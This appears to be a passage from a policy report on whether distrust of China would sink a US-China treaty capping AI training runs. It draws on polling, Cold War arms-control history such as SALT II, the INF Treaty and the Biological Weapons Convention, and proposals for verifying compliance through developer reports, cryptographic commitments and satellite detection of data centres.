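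Russia is the best comparison with a named rival. In the YouGov survey, 70% of Americans called Russia unfriendly or an enemy, 16 points more than said so of China. Yet 91% of registered voters wanted the United States to negotiate a new agreement with Russia that would keep or lower the existing limits on nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits*. YouGov ran that poll too, shortly before the New START treaty expired in February 2026, for the Initiative and another group, both of which favour arms control. Even if their choice of question added 20 points, a large majority of voters would support a treaty with a government that most Americans regard as hostile.

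Nuclear weapons are an easier case than AI, though. The limits with Russia already existed, so people were being asked to keep something familiar. Each side also had so many warheads that a few hidden ones would hardly matter. Someone could accept the risk of Russia hiding warheads and still, without contradiction, refuse to risk China cheating on AI, if they think a secret training run might decide which country comes out ahead.

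Other surveys also suggest that people can see China as a rival and still want international rules. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, an academic survey of US attitudes to AI governance, found that respondents rated American dominance in AI as very important and Chinese dominance as very unfavourable. Asked which of six kinds of institution they would most trust to manage advanced AI, they preferred multinational and public-private partnerships. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should decide on its development, international scientific bodies came top. Neither question described an agreement with China, but both show that competition does not lead most people to want the US government in sole charge.

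### How the wording changes the answer

Most polls that do mention China ask instead whether the United States should slow down or regulate AI if that lets China get ahead. The table shows how the results vary with the choice respondents were given.

| Poll | Choice offered | Caution, % | Speed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep safety rules even if development is slower, or develop as fast as possible | 80 | 9 |
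| Fox News, reported by Balara, 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80 | about 20 |
| America's New Majority Project, first asking | Limit rapid development in the US, or allow it | 66 | 19 |
| America's New Majority Project, after China came up | The same | 50 | 33 |
| Change Research, reported by Swartz, 2026 | Stricter rules even if the lead passes to China | majority | minority |
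| Politico, reported by Goddard, 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind | split | split |

The two rows from America's New Majority Project are the most informative, because the same people answered twice. After they considered the prospect of China leading the world in AI, support for limits fell by 16 points and support for speed rose by 14. Half of them still preferred limits, so the argument about China didn't create a majority for racing in that poll, even though three-quarters of the sample thought China's rulers would break an agreement.

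Voters seem to support stricter AI rules more than slowing down AI development. Swartz, who works for the polling firm Change Research, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation even when the alternative was keeping the lead over China. More Republicans agreed than disagreed. Yet in the September poll described in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), people were split on whether slowing down and possibly falling behind was acceptable, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were particularly likely to put the lead first. Part of the difference may come from the five months between the polls or from their samples. But "stricter rules" sounds like a problem for companies, while "slow down" makes the disadvantage to the country obvious, and a cap on training runs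 is clearly a way of slowing down.

Support for a policy can depend even more on the alternative offered than on whether the question mentions a rival. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, reports a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's. Only 21% chose the same ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. The Future of Life Institute found that just under two-thirds of Americans support an immediate pause, but many of them might have preferred a milder policy had it been offered, and the same would be true of support for a treaty.

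The share of Americans who call US leadership in AI important depends on the scale they are given. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans rated its importance at six or more out of ten. Pew's total rises to 77% when it includes the 34% who answered "somewhat important", so most Americans would like their country to lead, but fewer than half feel strongly about it.

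Voters are much more divided over working with other countries on AI than over rules for AI. Another Fox News poll found them almost evenly split between wanting the US to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation (51%) and wanting it to act independently (49%). In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on standards and 26% were opposed, well below the support for most of the domestic measures. A treaty with China would presumably get less support from the same respondents than coordination with allies, at least before anyone explained what the United States would receive in return.

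An early experiment tried to measure how this argument affects public opinion. In 2018, researchers at what became the Center for the Governance of AI told about 2,000 Americans that the US and China were starting an AI arms race. Some then read a short article arguing that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, some read one about the dangers of a race, and some read one about the two peoples' shared humanity. A control group read nothing more. The researchers asked everyone how much they agreed that the US should invest more in military AI, and how much they agreed that it should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

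*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, found that respondents on average agreed weakly with both a statement favouring cooperation and one favouring investment, and that answers to one hardly predicted answers to the other. Only those who had read about the dangers of a race agreed noticeably more with cooperation than with investment. Reading the article in favour of competition did not produce a preference for investment. Attitudes to China have hardened and then partly softened since 2018, and AI has become far more prominent, so the size of these effects would probably differ today. The finding that people don't see competing and cooperating as opposites has held up better. In polls cited by Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that argues for military restraint, 53% of Americans preferred cooperating with China to limiting its power, while 61% had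 an unfavourable view of it.

No published poll seems to have tested American support for a limit on AI that binds both the US and China, with a stated form of inspection. Pollsters have asked about a treaty without mentioning China, or about China without mentioning a treaty. Leaving out China probably inflates support. Asking whether America should hold back while China pulls ahead probably depresses it, because a working treaty would prevent that outcome. Support for a mutual cap most likely lies between the 50% who still chose limits after being reminded of China and the 77% who favoured a treaty with no named rival, which would be a majority, but possibly a thin one.

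### SALT II

Even with the support of a clear majority of voters, a treaty would need the Senate's approval. The pessimists' favourite example is SALT II, the second agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. The treaty would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, later 2,250, and each would have checked on the other mainly with its own satellites and listening posts.

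In 1979, most Americans liked the idea of arms control but doubted that the Soviet Union would keep its side of the bargain. In polls by NBC News and the Associated Press, around two-thirds or more favoured an agreement to limit nuclear weapons for most of the period before and just after SALT II was signed. Polls that asked about SALT II by name, or described its terms, found much less support and many people with no opinion. Public opinion on AI now follows a similar pattern, with broad approval for the principle, weaker approval for anything specific, and little trust in the other party.

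Fear of cheating was only one of several reasons senators resisted the treaty. Critics such as the Democratic senator Henry Jackson and the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze thought the terms were unequal, because the Soviet Union could keep 308 very large missiles of a kind the United States did not have. Other senators, including the Democrat Sam Nunn, wanted Carter to commit to higher defence spending first. The worry about cheating grew after the Iranian revolution, when the United States lost listening posts in northern Iran that it had used to monitor Soviet missile tests. Senator John Glenn, a Democrat, made this his main objection. The Foreign Relations Committee sent the treaty to the full Senate in November by only nine votes to six, with Glenn voting against.

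In late August Senator Frank Church, the committee's Democratic chairman and a supporter of the treaty, announced that there was a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. Church, who faced a hard re-election fight in conservative Idaho, said the Senate would not approve the treaty while the brigade remained. American intelligence later concluded that Soviet troops had been there since the early 1960s. In November Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran, which made Carter look weak. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off considering the treaty.

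Church's change of position is the clearest sign in this episode that voters' distrust can influence the Senate. He thought the treaty was good for the country but took a position that helped to defeat it, apparently because he feared how the brigade would look to voters at home. Neither the brigade nor the invasion broke any promise about nuclear weapons, but both hurt SALT II by adding to a general sense that the Soviet Union was aggressive. A crisis over Taiwan could hurt an AI treaty in the same way, even if China were keeping to the cap. Historians disagree about whether Carter could have found 67 votes without the invasion, since many senators were uncommitted.

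Distrust did not prevent all restraint under SALT II. The US and Soviet governments both said they would observe the treaty without ratifying it. Ronald Reagan, who had called it fatally flawed during the 1980 campaign, kept broadly to its limits until November 1986 while accusing the Soviet Union of violations. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985, so its main limits lasted longer than they would have if the Senate had approved it. However, the lack of ratification made the limits easier to abandon, because Reagan could do so by announcement.

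### The test ban vote of 1999

Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. The treaty needed 67 votes, but on 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected it, with 48 senators in favour, 51 against and one voting "present".

The public strongly supported the treaty. That summer, a poll by two firms, one that usually worked for Democrats and one for Republicans, found more than 80% in favour of ratification. Arms control groups paid for the poll, but other polls at the time also found clear majorities. Americans did not support the treaty out of trust in the other nuclear powers. In the spring of 1999, more of them viewed both Russia and China unfavourably than favourably, and in May a House committee reported that China had stolen American nuclear weapon designs.

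In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty even though a distrustful public supported it. This does not fit the pessimists' account, in which a distrustful public opposes a treaty and so defeats it. Only four Republicans voted in favour. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had refused for two years to hold hearings on the treaty because he wanted the Senate to deal first with the Kyoto climate agreement and changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. When Democrats pressed for action, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered a vote within about two weeks, which left little time to win anyone over. Sixty-two senators from both parties signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but a small group of conservatives would not agree.

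Opponents also raised serious objections, arguing that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads and that very small explosions would be hard to detect. Shortly before the vote, the *Washington Post* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency could not monitor low-yield Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported many arms control agreements, gave weak verification as one of his reasons for voting no. Such doubts have persisted, and in 2020 the State Department raised concerns about whether China was keeping to the standard of zero nuclear yield, though it did not say that it had detected a forbidden test.

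So distrust did help to defeat the test ban, but it was distrust among senators who had heard evidence about detection limits. A senator's estimate of p can be higher or lower than the public's, and it responds to different things. Better monitoring might have changed Lugar's mind, but a more favourable poll would not have. For at least 25 years after the defeat, the United States kept to the testing moratorium it had begun in 1992.

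The treaty was hardly an issue in the 2000 elections, and few voters punished senators for rejecting something that four-fifths of the public wanted. Even broad support can be shallow, because people who say yes to a pollster may not care enough to change their vote. The same could be true of opposition. If a president negotiated an AI treaty and 60% of Americans told pollsters they were against it, a senator who voted for it wouldn't necessarily lose votes.

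### What an AI treaty would face in the Senate

Opponents can block a treaty with far less than a national majority behind them. They need 34 senators, who could come from just 17 states, and the 17 least populous states contain only about 7% of Americans. Those states vote in very different ways, so they are unlikely to block a treaty together. Opposition is more likely to come from one party, as it did when the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. An AI treaty could therefore fail if about a third of the Senate, most of it probably from one party, saw some advantage in voting no.

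Republican senators have more reason than Democrats to oppose a treaty, judging by their voters' views. Republicans are more doubtful that China would comply, more attached to American leadership in AI and, if they voted for Trump, more inclined to put staying ahead first. Even so, Republican voters are not opposed to a treaty in principle. Between May and June 2026 the Program for Public Consultation surveyed 19,564 people in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts. In every state and district, at least 63% of Republicans supported a treaty on large-scale AI, and overall support ranged from 70% to 84%. Senators in competitive seats have the most need to worry about the other party's voters. Senators in safe seats are threatened only in their own party's primary, where fewer and usually more committed people vote.

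Voters also care more about AI now than they did about nuclear testing in 1999. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, while 27% were content with the pace. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. A senator voting against a treaty could therefore not count on public indifference, as opponents of the test ban could. But this attention might help the treaty's opponents too, because a campaign about Chinese cheating would reach people who already think about AI, and the repeated question from America's New Majority Project suggests that it would persuade some of them.

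## The view that verification can take the place of trust

People who think verification can take the place of trust believe that many voters reason as Senator Lugar did about the test ban, judging a treaty partly by how well their government can check compliance. They think a voter who expects China to cheat on an AI treaty will want more checking than one who trusts China, but will support the treaty if it provides enough. On this view, distrust makes an agreement harder to design and more intrusive for both countries, but doesn't rule it out.

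### How much checking a doubtful voter needs

The earlier condition for signing a treaty, p > L / (B + L), treated the loss from a breach as a single number. Verification splits that loss in two. Let c be what a country loses if the other side cheats and nobody notices in time, and d the smaller loss if its government catches the breach early enough to respond. Let q be the chance of catching a breach in time, and b the gain if the other side complies. As before, p is the voter's estimate of the chance that it will comply. The voter should support the treaty if

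p·b > (1 − p)·[(1 − q)·c + q·d]

The left side is the expected gain from compliance. The right side is the chance of cheating multiplied by the average loss from it, which falls as q rises.

Suppose a working treaty brings a gain of b = 1, an unnoticed breach a loss of c = 3, and a breach caught early a loss of d = 0.2. A voter who puts the chance of compliance at p = 0.25 expects a gain of 0.25 from compliance and a loss of 0.75 × (3 − 2.8q) from a breach, where q is the chance that a breach is caught early. The gain exceeds the loss only if q is above about 0.95. The table shows how this threshold changes with p.

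| Believed chance that the other side complies (p) | Chance of catching a breach in time that the voter needs (q) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | no value is high enough |
| 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0 |

Voters who think there is a 0.75 probability (p) that the other government will comply expect neither a net gain nor a net loss from the treaty without any checking, so any chance of detecting a breach makes it worthwhile. Voters who put p below one in six will reject the treaty however good the checking is, because they think a breach is very likely and even one caught early does some harm.

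Higher stakes require better checking. A voter who shares Aschenbrenner's fears and puts the loss from an unnoticed breach at 20 times the gain from a working treaty would need q above 0.86 if p is 0.75, and above 0.96 if p is 0.5.

Most people in a country can distrust a government and still favour a treaty with it, because a poll measures how many people trust that government, not the value each person gives p. Suppose 30% of voters put p at 0.75, 40% at 0.5 and 30% at 0.2, and only the first group tells pollsters that it trusts the other government, so a poll finds 70% distrust. If q were 0.6, only the first group would back the treaty, but raising q to 0.75 would win over the middle group and bring support to 70%.

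Better checking can also raise p, sometimes by a lot, by deterring cheating. Suppose the other side gains 3 from a breach that nobody notices and loses 1 if it is caught. It expects to gain from cheating only if 3(1 − q) is greater than q, which means q is below 0.75. Now take a voter who thinks there is a 25% chance that the other side is honest, a 25% chance that it will cheat regardless, and a 50% chance that it will cheat only if it expects to gain. Once q passes 0.75, this voter's p rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and the treaty goes from looking bad to looking good. In practice the change would be more gradual, since neither government would know q exactly.

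### The INF Treaty

The best-known example of distrustful governments relying on verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. It banned their countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet SS-20, the missile that most worried Western Europe, was hard for satellites to track because it moved on a truck.

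In the years before the treaty, most Americans did not expect the Soviet Union to keep its promises. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cited a 1986 survey in which 65% did not trust the Soviets to keep their word, and a Gallup poll in which 81% thought they had not lived up to SALT II. *Public Opinion About Arms Control*, a column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, reported that 74% thought the US should not sign an agreement if the Soviets refused verification. The column argued against arms control, and a refusal would itself have looked suspicious, so the 74% probably overstates how firmly people insisted on verification. Still, it suggests that many who distrusted the Soviets would consider a treaty with checks.

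In *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), Reagan quotes a Russian maxim, "trust, but verify", and Gorbachev replies, "You repeat that at every meeting".

The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* reproduces the treaty's inspection rules, which were designed to work with very little trust. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites, and inspectors checked the lists within 90 days of the treaty taking effect. Each side's inspectors then watched the other side destroy its missiles. Over 13 years, each side could also make up to 185 short-notice visits to the other's current and former sites, with 20 a year allowed for the first three years, 15 for the next five and ten for the last five.

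The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, was a particular problem because it assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed but that looked much like the banned SS-20 from outside. The treaty let American inspectors monitor the factory's gates around the clock and gave Soviet inspectors the same right at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah. For up to three years, each side could also ask the other, six times a year, to open the roofs of certain missile shelters and leave the missiles in view of its satellites.

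Short-notice visits alone would have given a low q. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the former Soviet Union had 133 declared sites, so 20 visits a year, chosen at random without repeats, had only about a 15% chance of reaching any particular one. Inspectors also had no right to search undeclared sites. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* admitted that the Soviets could hide a missile, but argued that they could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being noticed, so the missiles would have little military value. The ban therefore kept c small. This would be less true of AI, because a government could use a secretly trained model without test ranges or missile crews.

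The Los Angeles Times' *Americans Look More Favorably on Soviets* reported a poll of 1,826 adults, begun two days after the signing, in which 72% wanted the Senate to ratify the treaty and 11% did not. But the share who thought the US could verify Soviet compliance was only five points larger than the share who thought it could not. Nearly half said they would want to be "100% certain" that the Soviets were complying. So at least about one in six respondents must have wanted certainty and still supported a treaty that could not provide it. Perhaps they thought little was at stake, since the treaty covered only about 4% of the two countries' nuclear warheads.

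Americans had also warmed to the Soviet Union while the negotiators were working out the inspections. In the same poll, 57% rejected calling it an "evil empire", a description 55% had accepted three years earlier, and 58% had a favourable impression of Gorbachev. We therefore cannot tell from the poll how much of the support was due to the inspections, to warmer feelings or to Reagan himself. But people were still wary, and two-thirds thought that if Soviet troops left Afghanistan, they would leave a puppet government behind.

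The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet public backs superpower summit* reported that 86% of Muscovites in one official poll thought the summit had gone well, but that people were more hesitant about the INF Treaty. The treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the US 846, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019).

The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to five, after five months of scrutiny. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*, senators delayed the final debate for several days while Secretary of State George Shultz went to Geneva to settle questions from the Armed Services and Intelligence committees. So senators' distrust led them to clarify the treaty rather than reject it. The stakes were lower than in SALT II, though, and Reagan was harder to accuse of being soft on the Soviet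 Union than Carter had been.

Inspections under the INF Treaty largely worked. By May 1991 the US and the Soviet Union had destroyed all their declared missiles, and each had used its full quota of 60 short-notice visits, according to an official history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Over 13 years the US carried out 540 inspections of all types and the other parties carried out 311, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). But in 1990 East Germany disclosed that it held missiles banned by the treaty, which the Soviet Union had supplied and not declared.

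Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, though its ban was permanent. According to the US, Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. The US withdrew from the treaty in 2019, citing Russia's breach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The timing is only weak evidence that inspections had deterred Russia, because it could have developed a new missile at sites the inspectors had no right to visit.

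### The Biological Weapons Convention

A week before the Senate approved the INF Treaty, Senator Steve Symms proposed postponing it until the president could certify that the Soviet Union was complying with the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The Senate set his proposal aside by 86 votes to 11 (Voteview, 1988). The Soviet Union was in fact violating the biological weapons treaty, as Symms suspected.

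The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Even so, the US Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1974. Richard Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, and his advisers thought that biological weapons had little military use, so an undetected breach did not seem very harmful. If c is only 0.3, a voter who puts p at 0.25 should accept a treaty with no verification.

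Soviet officials broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the weapons programme who moved to the US, writes in *Biohazard* that the programme grew for 20 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972, and came to include more than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan.

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Without access to the site, outsiders could not determine which explanation was correct. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and other scientists doubted the American accusation. Some pointed out that the spores might have come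 from defensive research, which the Biological Weapons Convention allowed.

In 1990 the American and British governments confronted Moscow. According to a 2013 presentation by CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Alibek, who was still in the programme, took a prepared denial to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov replied that he knew "none of what is written here is true". The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reported that President Boris Yeltsin later admitted the outbreak had come from a military laboratory. Meselson himself then led the research that traced the spores to a military site called Compound 19, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

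The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that Soviet officials believed the US had never ended its own biological weapons programme, and that this belief encouraged theirs. Inspections might have corrected the mistake, but there were none. Verification can therefore also help an honest government show that it is complying.

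Comparing the INF Treaty with the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, gives unusually good evidence for the verification view because the two treaties overlapped. From 1988 the Soviet Union was destroying missiles in front of American inspectors while running a secret biological weapons programme under the same leader. A difference in the Soviet government's general honesty can't explain why it behaved differently under the two treaties. But the treaties differed in other ways, and a missile is much easier to find than a laboratory that could be making either vaccines or weapons. Inspections might not have caught the biological programme, at least not quickly.

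### After a breach comes to light

Verification can take the place of trust only if a government will act when it catches a breach. Dewey doubted this in 1987, pointing to a radar that the Soviet Union was building at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. American intelligence took about 18 months to notice the radar, and Dewey argued that the Soviets then faced almost no consequences. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, similarly argues that Washington is reluctant to punish violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

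If a government hesitates, d rises towards c. When d is 0.8, a voter who puts p at 0.5 needs q to be about 0.91 instead of 0.71. Once d reaches 1, no amount of checking will win that voter's support.

Responses to treaty violations have had mixed results. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that its Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty and agreed to dismantle it, after the US refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until it did. The US publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 and withdrew five years later. A delay that long would be far too slow for a cap on AI training, since a developer can finish a run in months. An AI treaty would need to specify in advance what each side may do after a breach, so that a response does not depend on a long argument in Washington or Beijing.

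### Surveys and experiments

Polls about different treaties can't show how much inspections affect public support. A better test would describe the same treaty to randomly chosen groups, varying only the inspections and the country on the other side. The formula predicts that inspections should matter much more when people distrust that country. With the values used earlier, raising q from 0 to 0.95 is worth about 2.0 to a voter who puts p at 0.25, but less than 0.3 to one who puts it at 0.9. No published experiment on an arms or AI agreement seems to have varied both the inspections and the country.

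The closest work on AI is a conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026). In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US chose between invented proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate the effect of each feature. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

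Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large, and it was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international rules.

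This result is discouraging for a US-China treaty, since the American and Chinese publics are the least enthusiastic about international rules. But it doesn't test the verification view, because the proposals did not mention inspections or name any partner. Some Americans who preferred national rules might have accepted international ones with strong checks.

A survey about an actual accusation of cheating gives some support to the view that verification can take the place of trust. In early 2019, when the Trump administration was leaving the INF Treaty over Russia's breach, the Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,131 registered voters on the treaty and asked whether the US should stay in it. Respondents had substantial concerns about Russian cheating, but these did not outweigh their support for the treaty, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Overwhelming majority believe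 U.S. should remain in controversial arms accord*. The survey did not randomly vary the treaty's terms, so it can't show whether respondents were counting on better verification or thought a treaty Russia had broken was better than none.

It is also unclear whether many people make anything like the calculation in the formula. In a 2023 survey on arms control with Russia and China, most of the 5,002 respondents in the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland said they knew little about the subject, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024). Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf argue that people who know so little rely on simple ways of framing a treaty, according to the centre's *New article on public support for arms control*. If so, the word "inspections" might reassure voters almost as much when inspections are weak as when they are strong. Senators with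 access to intelligence would be harder to satisfy, as the test ban vote showed.

### When inspections reveal too much

The main objection to the verification view is that governments may refuse the monitoring that distrust makes necessary. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, agree that enough monitoring would remove the need for trust. A government that could detect any cheating at once could respond as quickly as it would have without a treaty, so signing would not put it at a military disadvantage. Both sides would also save the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that such deals are rare because inspectors learn more than whether a country is complying.

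They set out the argument in a model with two countries, one that may build weapons and one that monitors it. The first country will keep a deal only if the reward it would lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance of losing it, is at least as large as its expected gain from arming in secret. This sets a minimum level of monitoring. But monitoring may also help the second country attack or outcompete the first. If the second country learns too much, it will gain more by breaking the deal and using what it has learned than by keeping the deal. This sets a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. In the earlier example, the Senate's demand for at least nine inspections a year and China's limit of eight could arise in this way.

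One of their examples is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct UN inspectors. The US was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding weapons and protecting him. Recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials worried that inspections would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, so his attempt to protect himself increased their distrust and contributed to the 2003 invasion.

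Their second case is the period between the world wars, when the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies could easily count battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspections, because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military production. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had. A large data centre resembles a 1930s aircraft factory more than a battleship, because outsiders may be able to see it without knowing whether its work is civilian or military. Inspections might also reveal a developer's methods or a government's intelligence work.

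Coe and Vaynman also think this trade-off explains most of the domestic opposition to arms control, since each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. That seems too strong, because quarrels unrelated to detection also helped defeat the test ban. But the trade-off does explain why governments cannot always overcome public distrust by offering more inspections.

Supporters of verification can reply that the trade-off depends on how negotiators design the inspections, and the INF Treaty is their best evidence. In March 1987 the US proposed inspections at any time and place, and was surprised when the Soviets accepted. American officials then decided they did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same freedom in the US, and the CIA told senators that it would not be in American interests. The final treaty limited inspectors to declared sites, and a sensor at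 Votkinsk could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Gorbachev's government also came to believe that its military opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, so letting inspectors in would cause embarrassment but little danger. This suggests that a country may accept more inspections when its leaders change. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, an introduction to her 2026 book, describes her argument that political uncertainty, including changes of leader, can make arms control possible.

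American voters were less worried about foreign inspectors than their officials were. In the December 1987 poll, respondents favoured more extensive inspections, including Soviet inspections inside the US, by three to one. Voters might worry more about Chinese inspectors in American data centres. But in 1987 it was governments that limited inspections, to protect their secrets, while the public wanted more checking because of its distrust.

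Coe and Vaynman suggest several ways to ease the trade-off. Better sensors could let a country check on its rival from outside, and more open societies are easier to monitor without inspectors. Governments can also accept imperfect checking, as in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which gave inspectors much better access to nuclear plants than to military bases. Alternatively, a third party could inspect both sides and report only whether each was complying. That would protect secrets only if both governments trusted the inspectors to report honestly and to keep spies out of their teams, which the UN inspectors in Iraq had failed to do.

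## How each way of checking an AI agreement depends on trust

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to check whether countries are complying with a cap on AI training runs. All of them reduce the need to trust the rival government, but people must then trust someone else, such as satellite analysts, chipmakers, inspectors or a developer's own staff. Most methods also require people to accept some foreign scrutiny at home.

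Much of this work builds on Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training and that developers log each large run. Inspectors could then take a few chips, compare the fingerprints with the log, and repeat small parts of the run to confirm that the log is genuine. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, sorts methods by the access they need. Some need little or nothing from the country under suspicion, some need its permission, and others work only if countries first agree on rules for advanced hardware.

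*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into parts. For a cap on training runs, inspectors would need to establish whether the runs that developers reported stayed under the cap, whether the reports account for everything that known data centres did, and whether anyone has a hidden data centre or enough scattered chips to do the same job. A government that wants to cheat will do so wherever its rival is least able to detect it. If inspectors would catch 95% of breaches at known sites but only 20% at hidden ones, the chance of catching a breach is close to 20%, because the cheating government would use a hidden site.

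### Reports by companies and governments

A treaty could start by having each developer report to its government every training run above, say, a tenth of the cap, with the dates, the number of chips and the total operations. The two governments would then exchange the lists. This needs no new technology, and the US-China incident channel already works on the same principle.

A government can leave things out of its reports, so people who rely on reports alone must trust the rival government completely. Reports are more useful alongside other evidence, because they commit a government to claims that others can check. Baker and colleagues describe a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations. Few AI companies would have a reason to do that, and an auditor could ask to see the forecasts.

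Developers also have secrets to protect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests they could use cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a file, which changes if the file changes but does not reveal what is in it. A developer could give the other government a commitment for each model and its training data. If a dispute arose, the developer could show the files to an agreed tester, who would recompute the string to confirm that nobody had altered them. That would not prove that the chips had run those files, so inspectors would still need evidence from the data centre.

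Americans would have to accept that the Chinese government would receive summaries of private companies' work. These reports would reveal far less than the joint research that most Americans oppose, but a treaty's opponents would probably present the two as similar.

### Satellites and intelligence

A state can use its own satellites and spies without anyone's permission, and its public has to accept almost nothing new, because foreign satellites already photograph the country. But satellites can miss smaller data centres. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), they reliably find those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which analysts use as a unit of computing power. In one test, software that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it.

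The main clue is the cooling equipment. A centre with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside a building of about 2,000 square metres. A centre with 1,000 can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals and hotels. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

Whether this is good enough depends on where negotiators set the cap. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers usually get around 40% of that in training. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to exceed two possible caps at that speed.

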